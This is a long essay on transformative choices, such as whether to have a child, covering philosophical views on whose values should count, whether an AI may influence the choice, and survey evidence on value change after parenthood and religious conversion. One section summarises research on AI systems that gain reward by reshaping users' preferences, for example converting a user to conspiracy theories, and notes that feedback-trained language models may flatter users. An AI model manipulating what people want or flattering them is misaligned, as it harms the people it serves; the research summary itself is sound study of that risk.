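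Mara could face the same problem with a drug that made her perfectly content to do nothing. Present Mara rates that life at 0 and the drugged Mara would rate it at 10, so it scores 10 − 10w. The drug is then the best of her three options if w is below 0.2, having a child is best between 0.2 and 0.4, and research is best above 0.4. If the drugged Mara's contentment counted as 20 on the same scale, the drug would be best whenever w is below 0.65.

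Pettigrew's remedy is again to give a self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. Research beats the drug only if the drugged Mara's weight is below 7 divided by her rating, which is 0.35 for a rating of 20 and 0.1 for 70. The remedy works only if the weight falls at least as fast as the contentment rises. It also gives a mother and a drugged Mara the same weight if their values are equally far from Mara's present ones, although most people would say that how each came by her values also matters.

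### An AI that can change what people want

These problems become more serious when somebody else can influence the choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers governments that "nudge" citizens towards certain options. One proposed test is whether the citizens themselves would judge the nudge legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that citizens may approve afterwards only because the nudge has changed their values.

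Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI acts step by step. The model has states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues added a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, they call the problem "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

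In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he hates them, and being shown one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that the AI could have instead of, or including, this one:

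| Objective | Whose values score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | It can lock people into old values or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would probably have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
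| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's values at that moment, with no planning ahead | The AI is less capable, and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
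| ParetoUD | All the values the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

They found that every objective either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. They also argue that existing systems resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are close to real-time reward. Language models that learn from people's ratings of their answers are close to final reward, which may help explain why they flatter users.

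Carroll and colleagues also studied real-time reward in a simple case with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. They proved that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher after it than it could ever be without it. This is close to the Stoic objection, except that the AI adapts the person's desires for them.

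Initial reward avoids this by using only the person's starting values, much like the view that the present self should keep authority. But Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would hate it once he was a poet. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a form of privileged reward. Their model covers only states of mind that a person could reach, so it leaves out an idealised Mara who may never exist. Its reward functions also can't directly score a change from one set of values to another, which makes it hard to represent Fred's wish to stop hating.

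Pettigrew's weighted sum is not among the eight objectives, but it fits the model. Under real-time reward, each self scores only its own moment, whereas in his sum each self scores the whole life. Suppose the AI can show Bob a conspiracy theory at every step or do nothing, which scores zero. The original Bob scores each step of exposure at −100 and the converted Bob scores it at +100, so under the sum the AI should convert him whenever the original Bob has less than half the weight. The sum protects Bob only if whoever sets the weights has already decided that the converted Bob should count for less. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can even seem desirable if we keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story. Mara's 4, 7 and 9 could likewise describe a woman considering heroin, so an AI can't work out from the numbers alone what weight the later self deserves.

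ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, needs no weights. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any that could be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. An AI following this rule could not steer Mara towards motherhood, because present Mara rates that below staying as she is. This would hold even if the mother rated her life at 900. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule often leaves an AI with nothing to do. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values should count.

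## The view that the choice must be left to the person

ParetoUD stops an AI from steering Mara only because her possible selves disagree. If they all preferred having the child, the rule could let the AI arrange it. Some philosophers would object even then, because they think Mara's act of choosing itself deserves respect. On this view, the AI may tell her the procedure's result but must not make the choice for her. This differs from giving authority to her present values, because an AI could follow those values exactly when choosing for her and still take a decision that was hers to make.

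### Opting, converting and drifting

Leaving a choice to someone assumes that there is a moment when they make it. In *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways in which people enter a new life, and only the first clearly includes such a moment.

Opting is a deliberate choice that cannot be undone and is likely to change the chooser's beliefs and desires. The chooser knows this and believes that the alternatives are real. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" afterwards, so a physicist who could have been a concert pianist may keep comparing her life with the one she turned down.

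Converting changes a life just as deeply, but the convert feels compelled and later regards the old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live among the peasants. Changing one's religion isn't always converting in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so their choice was closer to an ordinary decision or to opting.

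Drifting is a series of small decisions, none of which seems important at the time. The person sees only in retrospect that these decisions together set the course of their life. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study which found that lawbreakers often drift into a life of crime without ever deciding on one.

Mara would be opting if she sat down at 35 and decided whether to have a child. She would be converting if she held a friend's baby and felt there was nothing left to decide. She would be drifting if she put the question off each year until she finished the next grant application, and found at 45 that it was already settled.

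The view that the choice must be left to the person suits opting best. A convert doesn't experience a choice that anyone could leave to them. A drifter makes many choices but never the one that matters, and a helper who only stays out of the way lets the drifting continue. To give the drifter a real choice, the helper would have to point out that one exists, which the drifter might not welcome. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard that they pretend the decision is an ordinary one, or arrange things so that one option comes to seem inevitable.

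She doubts that anyone can opt rationally, in the sense of finding the best option, because the choice changes the beliefs and desires the person will use to judge what is rational. But a person can sometimes proceed reasonably by breaking the big step into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before emigrating. This doesn't work for having a child, which can't be tried first and then reversed. Small steps also carry a risk, since people who don't notice where the steps lead can drift into a big change.

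### Choosing in order to find out

Nobody can value a transformed life in advance, but Paul's own solution is that Mara can at least know whether she wants to find out what motherhood is like. Paul writes of having a child, in a passage quoted in McQueen's *Choosing to be changed*, that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Mara can rationally have a child if she wants to discover a mother's experiences and preferences, whatever they turn out to be, and can rationally decline if she prefers not to.

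This proposal explains how Mara could choose, but not why nobody else may choose for her. Her wish to find out is one of her present preferences, so a procedure could detect it and act on it. The proposal also gives little help with a choice between two new lives because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, wanting discovery can favour a new life over the existing one, but not one new life over another. If Mara had to choose between the child and the enhancement, either would satisfy her curiosity.

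McQueen objects that discovery is often the wrong kind of reason. If a pregnant woman said she had decided to have a child to find out what it was like, we would expect her to add something about wanting to love and care for someone. A husband who asked his wife why she had married him would also be dissatisfied with that answer. These choices affect other people, who can reasonably expect reasons that take them into account. Paul accepts that people may have other reasons, so the two disagree mostly about how much weight discovery should get.

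McQueen proposes that people consult their "practical identity", the values, roles and commitments that they endorse. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in wartime Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. Working there may change those values, but McQueen replies that someone who cares about integrity wants her decision to express who she is now, whatever she thinks later. The value of discovery could still decide between the options for someone whose commitments supported both equally.

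McQueen is right that curiosity alone is a weak reason for having a child. But McQueen's appeal to practical identity makes it easier for a procedure to take over the choice, because an AI that knew Julia's commitments could work out that they favoured Syria. The appeal largely restores the authority of present values, and that authority doesn't determine who has to choose.

### A right to find out

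Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when we may try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. In one example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi denies that Charlie may do so just because parenthood would change Adam for the worse, because stopping him would be in his best interests, or because having a child would fail to maximise his expected utility. Charlie can't know what parenthood would be like for Adam, even if he has children himself. If he did know, he would still have to choose arbitrarily between the interests of Adam now and those of Adam as a father. But it would also be wrong to say that nobody may ever interfere, since we may obviously stop someone who wants to experience a killing spree.

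Akhlaghi's own answer is that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-authorship. Adam doesn't control what sort of father he will turn out to be, but he can control whether he finds out, and Akhlaghi thinks people need some such control to see themselves as themselves. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice, so Charlie doesn't have to weigh one Adam against another.

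Other people have a corresponding duty not to interfere, but stronger moral reasons can outweigh it. For example, the wrongness of killing outweighs the would-be killer's right, and a friend's duty to protect someone from pointless injury outweighs that person's right to find out what it is like to cut off the lower half of their body. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core values, so interfering with someone's decision to go to university needs more justification than interfering with their decision to try a cheeseburger for the first time.

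Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. An argument can come so early or so forcefully that it prevents someone from thinking the matter through. The persuader may also pretend to know what the choice would be like for the other person. But Akhlaghi accepts some advice that people ask for, such as factual information, according to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he finished the paper. By this standard, an AI could answer Mara's questions about fertility at 40, but it shouldn't begin every conversation by telling her how happy she would be as a mother. But if the AI could predict her happiness, it would not be pretending to know, and only the objections about timing and pressure would remain.

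Akhlaghi focuses mainly on people whom others try to stop from changing. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a matching right to refuse transformation and affirm who one already is. In an example adapted from the film *The Terminator*, a visitor from the future demands that Sarah Connor have a son who will be needed to save humanity. Perhaps she ought to have him, but there is still something wrong with demanding it. In a more ordinary example, parents would wrong a 17-year-old by forcing him to skip his last year of school and start university, even if this would make him happier. Bullies and criminals may forfeit the right, because the way they live now violates the rights of others. Together, the two rights would forbid an AI from pushing Mara in either direction.

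Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, doubt that Akhlaghi has discovered a new right. They argue that it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and that it would also cover many choices unlikely to transform anyone. The case of the would-be killer supports this doubt. It is strange to say that he has a right to discover himself by killing people and that his victims' lives merely outweigh it. It seems more natural to say that he never had such a right. But Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald agree with Akhlaghi that interfering in such choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than people assume, so his practical advice can still hold without the right.

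### Committing when reasons run out

In Paul's cases, something that happens after the choice, such as living with the child, changes the person. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) focuses more on choices that change a person simply by being made. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may have become someone else before she treats any patients there.

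Most theories of rational choice assume that people have their reasons first and choose well by following them. Chang argues that committing to an option can itself create a reason for choosing it. The danger is that a mafioso could then give himself a good reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Chang avoids this by letting a commitment settle a choice only when all the person's other reasons leave open what they should do.

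In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) uses the same idea to explain why some choices are hard. Chang argues that the reasons run out without making either option better, not that the chooser lacks information, and calls such options "on a par". Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* quotes the paper's conclusion that people then have the power to create new reasons for themselves, and that by using this power "we make ourselves who we are".

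In Pettigrew's weighted sum, having a child came out ahead only if Mara's present self had a weight below 0.4. If any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 is reasonable, a procedure could do the arithmetic correctly without showing which option is better. On Chang's account, Mara can create a new reason for motherhood by committing to it wholeheartedly, and she could equally create one for research.

Chang's argument gives a better ground for leaving the choice to Mara than her ignorance does, because the deciding reason doesn't exist until she commits. But it covers only choices that her other reasons don't settle. If those reasons clearly favoured research, the argument wouldn't show that an AI had to wait for her. It also depends on the disputed claim that people can create reasons by an act of will. A sceptic could say that when neither option is better, tossing a coin is as good as committing.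 Chang could answer that a coin would select an option without committing Mara to it.

### Working towards values not yet grasped

Chang focuses on the choice itself, whereas Agnes Callard looks at the years around it. Callard's account of aspiration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, concerns people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur, for example, can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. She can still begin rationally because she has what Callard calls "proleptic" reasons, which are provisional and aim at a good she only dimly grasps.

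Callard thinks that parenthood is often less of a leap than Paul suggests. Prospective parents may spend a long time thinking and learning about parenthood, so the decision to go ahead is only one part of a longer change. Callard also objects that Paul's proposal gives no way to value one discovery above another. An aspirant can do this because she wants a particular value, not just any new one.

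Aspiration and drifting both proceed by small steps, but an aspirant is trying to acquire new values. Mara would be aspiring if she spent weekends with her sister's children because she hoped to learn to care about family life as her sister does. If she went only because her sister kept asking, she might drift into the same values. An aspirant also differs from Gandhi, who took his pills only for the money.

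A procedure that extrapolated Mara's values might show her an idealised self who already appreciated family life. That could encourage her, but she would still have to learn to appreciate it herself, just as hearing a recording of her future playing wouldn't teach her the piano. Callard's account therefore supports leaving the learning to Mara, while letting a helper offer lessons and introductions. It offers less guidance if she doesn't aspire to motherhood at all. People can also aspire to things that turn out to be worthless or cruel, so working towards a value doesn't guarantee that it is worth having.

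### A predictor that knows the answer

This view resembles Yudkowsky's instruction that CEV keep options open and wait where humanity has yet to decide. He observes that a single person's future can also depend on an unmade decision, since millions of later decisions may depend on what kind of person someone decides to be. When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

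However, CEV waits here because of spread, meaning that it can't predict the decision, so a better predictor would have less reason to wait. Other passages in the essay come closer to respecting the act of choosing. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that there is a grand moral theory to be found, and expects that people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He also says that at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to people now alive. In his picture of a pleasant world, CEV would set a few background rules that people could understand, and would not optimise every detail of individual lives. Such a rule might make it possible to have a child at any age and let Mara decide whether to have one.

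Even if an AI knew for certain that Mara would decide to have a child, most of the grounds for waiting for her decision would remain. Akhlaghi could no longer argue that nobody knows how her life would go, but Mara still wouldn't be the author of a decision that somebody else had carried out before she made it. For Chang, a predicted commitment is not yet a commitment, just as knowing that your neighbour will promise you her car tomorrow doesn't entitle you to take it today. The AI might also foresee everything that Mara would learn as an aspirant, but she would not yet have learned any of it. Only Paul's proposal gives little reason to wait, because the AI could establish that Mara wanted to find out what having a child would be like.

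In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman ask whether people facing these decisions have any preferences to base them on. If Mara has none, the AI could correctly predict what she will choose, but that wouldn't show that she wants it now. If the AI acted before she chose, it would skip the deliberation in which she would have formed the preference.

### Whether leaving the choice open is neutral

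A predictor this good would also know how Mara's choice depends on what it tells her. Suppose she would have a child if she first heard about the average rise in parents' family satisfaction, but would stay childless if she first heard how many parents regret their choice. Both facts are accurate. The AI has to mention one first, present both together, or say nothing, and it can foresee what she will do in each case. Even if it tells her everything relevant and lets her decide, it can know that its wording determined her choice.

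Leaving the choice to her still means something despite this. The AI could follow a rule that doesn't depend on which option she will choose, such as answering her questions in the order she asks them. A court's rules of evidence affect verdicts too, but a judge who follows them is doing something very different from one who admits evidence to get a particular verdict. The AI's rule would be neutral in its aim, though not in its effects, and somebody would still have to choose it.

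Human institutions have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of retirement schemes that enrol people unless they opt out, which leave everyone free to refuse but greatly increase how many people save. It also discusses how schools and universities shape what their students come to want, and how a society makes some ways of understanding oneself easier to find than others. Disabled people, for instance, often see themselves presented as brave inspirations, but much less often as people thriving in unconventional bodies. If Mara talked to an AI every day, the lives she could imagine for herself might depend partly on which ones it brought up. Yudkowsky admits a similar problem with CEV as a whole. Its programmers have to choose an initial definition of volition, and different initial definitions might lead to different final ones.

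Waiting can also decide a matter. Deaf children who receive cochlear implants ideally get them before the age of about three, so parents who leave the choice to the child will in practice have chosen against an early implant. Mara is an adult and can choose for herself, but her fertility will decline with age, so an AI that waits long enough for her decision will have helped to make it. Telling her, unasked, that she has only a few years left might count as interference on Akhlaghi's account, but if the AI says nothing, she might end up childless without ever having chosen to be.

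## How much becoming a parent changes people's values

Much of the argument over Mara depends on the assumption that motherhood would reverse how she ranks research and family. Researchers have followed thousands of people through the birth of a child and found that the parents' values changed little on most measures, which weakens some of the arguments about Mara. But the surveys mostly measure broad aims, so they may miss the main change, which is that a new parent becomes attached to one particular person.

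### Change that happens anyway

People's values shift over the years whether or not they have children, so a study of parents needs something to compare them with. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured people's values twice, many of them before and after an event such as emigration or war. The average difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which psychologists count as small. In some of the studies no such event came between the two surveys, and the differences were about as large. For conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), the difference was 0.46 in the studies without an event and 0.40 overall. For openness to change, which includes values such as self-direction and stimulation, it was 0.36 without an event and 0.30 overall.

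These averages are a poor standard for comparison. Sampling error could explain only about 2 per cent of the variation between the studies' results, and Pop and David considered the results too varied for a single overall figure. They also planned a separate analysis of births but published no result for it. Their tables leave out any analysis that rested on fewer than two studies or was not statistically significant, so we can infer little about parents from the missing result.

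The figures also seem to ignore the direction of change. Pop and David predicted that values would change but not which way, and every average in their tables is positive. Taken literally, the averages mean that self-enhancement values such as power and achievement rise by 0.28 over time, and that universalism and benevolence, which lie opposite them on Schwartz's circle, rise by 0.37. Yet *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years, found that self-enhancement falls with age. The most likely explanation is that Pop and David dropped the minus signs, though they don't mention doing so and they describe some of the results as increases. If so, chance differences would add to the average even if people's values hadn't changed. In a study of 36 people, the smallest in the collection, chance alone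 would typically produce a difference of about 0.13 in either direction, assuming that each person's two answers correlated at 0.5.

In the German panels, all the values that Smallenbroek and colleagues measured kept changing until about the age of 40, and most people have their first child before then. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person in their Dutch survey ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of respondents and averaged only 0.48 in the youngest generation. Some of this apparent change is noise. Still, if Mara is 35 now and never has a child, she will probably not have exactly the same priorities at 47, so her present self would have some disagreement with her later self whether or not she became a parent.

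### Whether people choose lives that already suit them

Parents might have different values from other people because parenthood changed them. Psychologists call it socialisation when people take on values that fit their new life. Or people who already had those values might have been more likely to become parents, which is called self-selection.

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues looked for both in English police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited the new life soon after it began. In their second week of training, for example, the police recruits already cared more about conformity and power, and less about self-direction, than 912 other British people of similar ages. Nine months later, after placements in prisons and some operational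 duty, none of the recruits' average scores had changed significantly. But only 39 recruits answered both surveys, which was enough to detect a medium-sized change but not a small one.

The recruits' average score for security stayed stable, but their individual scores at the start barely predicted their scores nine months later, with a correlation of 0.12. Bardi and colleagues think safety may have become more important to some recruits and less important to others, since police officers protect other people's safety by risking their own.

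Socialisation was more evident among the Polish migrants. Bardi and colleagues argue that this is because migration changes many parts of life at once, whereas a police officer who values independence can still find it in a hobby. By the same reasoning, parenthood should change people's values more than a new job does, because it also affects life outside work.

Self-selection into parenthood seems to be common. Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025), in *The motivational foundations of childbearing*, surveyed 1,122 childless Israelis aged 18 to 35. Those who valued tradition and caring for people close to them more had more positive attitudes to having children, and those who valued self-direction more had less positive ones. In a dissertation on life goals, Buchinger found that the importance women gave to a career and to having children helped predict whether they became parents, while men's goals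 did not. Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli (2026), in *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, studied 33,642 women aged 20 to 39 and found that openness and conservation values were strongly associated with whether a woman had become a mother. Each woman answered only once, so the study doesn't show whether the values or the child came first.

Mara guards her independence, so she resembles the people least drawn to having children. Studies of new parents mostly follow people whose values suited parenthood better than hers do. Those people may have had less reason to change, so their average change may underestimate hers.

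### Values and goals before and after the birth

In *Value change in men and women entering parenthood*, Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values. This is the result closest to what Paul describes. If Mara changed in this way, she would value security and tradition more, relative to her independence. Lindström and colleagues cite the result as a reason to think that motherhood partly causes the difference between mothers and other women. But in the German panels, people of this age drift towards conservation anyway, so only a shift beyond that drift would be an effect of having a child.

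*Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* (Wehner, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn, 2021) included a comparison group to allow for ordinary drift. In a Dutch study, 248 first-time parents and 294 people in childless relationships rated the importance of achievement, power, variation, intimacy, affiliation and altruism. People largely kept their own order of priorities and their positions relative to one another, and there was little sign that the averages changed as people became parents. The stable positions make it unlikely that large individual changes cancelled out in the averages, as they may have done among the police recruits.

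However, the women who were about to become mothers already cared less about achievement and variation than the other women. *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that the parents answered the first questionnaire six weeks before the due date and the later one a year after the birth. The women were therefore well over seven months pregnant when they first answered, and many had presumably been planning a child for longer. If their ambitions had faded during that time, the study would count this as self-selection, although it could equally be an early effect of becoming a parent. Wehner and her colleagues acknowledge that two measurements can't show when such a shift happens.

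McHugh (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers*, also followed women from pregnancy until after the birth. The structure of their values did not change, though some values became more important and others less so. But the women were less able to fulfil their values after the birth, and this was linked to their well-being. Similarly, Mara might care about independent work as much as ever but get less of it, without being transformed. Her later self would then judge motherhood by roughly the values she has today, and a procedure would need a good forecast of her circumstances more than a rule about whose values count.

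### Attitudes to work, family and the planet

Parenthood has clearer effects on narrower attitudes. In *Entry into Parenthood and Gender Role Attitudes*, Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues used a British panel survey to follow 3,892 people aged 16 to 50 who had no children in 2010–11. By 2012–13, 227 of the women and 155 of the men had become parents. The survey asked how far people agreed with four statements, such as that family life suffers when a woman has a full-time job. Their answers gave a score from 4, the most traditional, to 20, the most egalitarian. Compared with women who remained childless, new mothers moved 0.67 points towards the traditional end, or two-thirds of a step on one of the four questions. Their average fell from 14.74 to 14.08, still on the egalitarian side of the neutral score of 12. The change among new fathers was smaller and not statistically significant.

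Nearly all of this change came from women who had been strongly egalitarian. Those who scored 16 or more beforehand moved 1.21 points, while neither men nor women with lower scores changed significantly. Equally egalitarian women who stayed childless would also have tended to score lower the next time, because some people in any group picked for high scores got them by luck. That tendency therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups.

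Mothers' circumstances after the birth made a large difference. Egalitarian mothers who used no outside childcare moved 1.27 points further than those who did, and those who left paid work to look after the child full-time moved 2.58 points further than those who did not. Grinza and colleagues suggest that the women were resolving a conflict between their beliefs and their behaviour. A woman who believes that couples should share paid work, but can't find an affordable nursery, may find her belief easier to change than her situation. Some women may also have become more traditional for other reasons and then chosen to stay at home. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared districts and found that egalitarian mothers moved 1.86 points where people held more traditional views, and 0.76 points elsewhere.

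If constraint explains the change in values, the case resembles Pettigrew's example of someone who learns to love an oppressive government. Suppose Mara came to think mothers belong at home because she had no choice but to stay there. Her approval of that life would be weak evidence that it had been good for her. A system that correctly predicted her later attitudes would partly be predicting whether she could find a nursery.

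The direction of the change also varies. Baxter's *Men and women shift to more sexist gender attitudes about mothering* (2015) describes a study of nearly 1,800 new parents in Australia, in which both mothers and fathers became more traditional. Grinza and colleagues mention an American study by Vespa in which married parents became less egalitarian after having a child, while unmarried women tended to become more egalitarian. In an earlier version of the British study, *How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (2017), women's attitudes changed only some time after the birth, so Wehner's follow-up at one year may have been too early to catch some changes.

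Two other findings concern Mara's trade-off. *Attitudes to work and parenthood*, a survey of young Swedish adults, found that family events such as moving in with a partner or having a child shifted attitudes to parenthood and attitudes to work in opposite directions. *These are my values*, by the research group GRAPE, reports that women who become mothers grow more likely to agree that people need children to be fulfilled. A mother who comes to believe this will think less of the childless life she gave up, whatever that life would have been like. This is a reason to be cautious about asking her to compare the two lives.

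Attitudes to matters outside the family hardly change. Zoch and Kapelle (2025), in *From parenthood to planet care?*, tested the common expectation that parents worry more about the planet because their children will have to live on it. They used German survey data from 1984 to 2020 that included 3,746 first and second births, and followed parents for up to ten years afterwards. The probability that a parent was "very concerned" about the environment or the climate changed by no more than about two percentage points, which is under 5 per cent of a standard deviation. If anything, concern fell slightly around the time of the birth.

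Mothers and fathers differed, but the difference is hard to attribute to a general change of outlook. Fathers became slightly less worried about the environment and slightly more worried about the climate, while mothers tended to do the reverse. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, found no significant change in parents' beliefs about climate change in a New Zealand sample with about 1,500 births. Parenthood seems to change people's opinions mainly where a child changes their daily lives, in work, childcare and running a home.

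### Regret

These results don't measure whether parents think they chose well. Judging by the German survey of parental regret, a system that predicted every parent would later endorse the choice would be wrong about roughly one in five. But regret doesn't show whether a parent's values have changed. One mother may regret having a child because she still wants the career she had before. Another may value family life more than before, but regret her choice because hers has gone badly.

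This is also a strange question to ask a parent. A mother might believe that she would have been happier without children and still refuse to say she regrets having them, because that would feel like wishing her daughter did not exist. Asking about satisfaction avoids this difficulty, but the answer depends on whether the question is about family life or life as a whole. Tran and colleagues found that people became more satisfied with their family life after a birth, whereas Villiger cites British and German panels in which overall life satisfaction had dropped below its earlier level by the time the child was two or three, and stayed there. It seems that many parents are less satisfied than they used to be but would not undo their choice. Maximising Mara's later satisfaction might therefore mean advising her against having a child whom she would never afterwards have given up.

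### What broad value scales miss

Schwartz's surveys measure broad aims, which don't include love for a particular child. Mara could answer every question on a values survey the same way before and after having a daughter, and still have become someone who would abandon a discovery to sit with her sick child.

The scales also make such a change hard to detect in other ways. Bardi and colleagues point out that benevolence, which includes caring for the people one is close to, is usually the most important of the ten values, so it has little room to rise. A scale may also count a parent's love as a different value. One of the German panels that Smallenbroek and colleagues used had no questions designed for Schwartz's theory, so the researchers measured conservation by how important people found a happy partnership and having children. A father who became devoted to his son but didn't come to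 care more about custom or order would appear to have become more conservative.

Attachment to one person can reverse a preference without changing general values. In Pettigrew's example, a woman with a virus will prefer whichever child she has to the one she might have had, and her general values needn't differ between the two cases. So stable survey scores don't refute Paul, whose definition of personal transformation requires only a change in something important that a person cares about. The scores don't confirm her view either, because the surveys did not measure attachment to a particular child, the change that would matter most.

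One could reply that loving a new person isn't a change of values. Mara already thinks that people should love and look after those who depend on them, and as a mother she would simply have one more person to love. If so, her present values already give her a reason to care about the child, and much of the conflict with her later self disappears. This reply is convincing for someone who has always wanted a family, but less so for Mara, because she would also have to accept that her independence mattered less than she had thought.

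### How far apart the two Maras would be

For most people who have children, it may make little practical difference which self should decide. Many wanted a child beforehand, their broad values change only slightly, and most don't say they regret having one. Their present and later selves will usually both favour the child, and so will any weighted sum of the two. The dispute matters for somebody like Mara, who would be choosing against her current values. People like her are less likely to have children, so surveys of parents include relatively few of them. The finding about egalitarian British mothers suggests that people whose attitudes fit parenthood least may change most, but it concerns gender roles and may not extend to everything else Mara cares about.

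The survey evidence also affects how much a later self should count. In Pettigrew's weighted sum, a large enough discount for the distance between Mara's present values and those she would have as a mother would tip the result against having a child. If we measure the distance by basic values, such a large discount is hard to justify, because by 47 her values might have moved little further with a child than without one. If attachments to particular people count as well, the distance could be great. Pettigrew's theory needs a way to choose between these measures, and surveys of basic values can't provide one.

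Rosati's worry that a fully informed advisor would be a stranger is also somewhat weaker here. An advisor who knew motherhood from experience would probably still share most of Mara's general aims, and could explain much of her advice by appealing to them. In Yudkowsky's terms, she would not be at a long distance from Mara. But the two could agree that knowledge, independence and love all matter, and still disagree about whether Mara should give up some of her research for a child whom only one of them loves.

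## How much gaining or losing a religion changes people's values

Churches teach their members to honour tradition and help their neighbours. Becoming a parent doesn't come with similar teaching about what to value, so broad surveys of values should detect the effects of conversion more easily than those of parenthood. Psychologists of religion have long thought that conversion changes people's goals and values but not their basic personality. However, most of the older evidence came from asking converts about their past, or from comparing believers with non-believers at a single moment. A few research teams have since followed people from before they converted.

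### Forty-six converts

The most detailed study of this kind is *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues. They recruited Chinese participants through churches and universities in Hong Kong and Macau, and through Facebook advertisements. Of the 455 participants who were not Christians at the start, 46 became Protestants within three years, 44 of whom had previously had no religion. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who remained non-believers, matched for gender, age, education and household income. Each group's average age was about 24. Everyone completed Schwartz's values survey and a personality questionnaire at the beginning and the end.

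People's earlier values and personality did not predict whether they would convert, and neither did major life events or having religious friends. But the odds of converting were about 19 times higher for people who already thought that there was only one true religion than for those who thought that several could be true, or that all were at best partly true. This estimate is very imprecise. The standard error that Hui and colleagues report implies a range of about 6 to 58, and another of their statistics implies an even wider one.

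Tradition became more important to the converts over the three years. They started at the same level as the non-believers and ended closer to the Christians. Benevolence also became more important to the converts, but less important to both other groups. Achievement became less important in general, with the steepest drop among the converts. Power became more important to the non-believers and changed little for the other groups. Changes in personality did not differ between the three groups.

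The converts also came to care less about conformity, which made them less like other Christians. Hui and colleagues suggest that joining a minority religion in a secular society requires some willingness to resist social pressure, and they expect the converts to value conformity more again as they spend time among Christians. Their discussion contradicts this result by listing conformity among the values that converts acquire.

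These changes were modest. The average rise in benevolence, for example, was about 0.43 times the standard deviation of the converts' individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the converts valued benevolence no more than before.

### How much the result can bear

With only 46 converts, the study had a good chance of detecting differences in values before conversion of about half a standard deviation, but could easily have missed smaller ones. Before converting, the converts were midway between the Christians and the non-believers on conformity, and Hui and colleagues accept that valuing conformity may make people more likely to convert. It is safer to conclude that earlier values predict conversion weakly than that they don't predict it at all.

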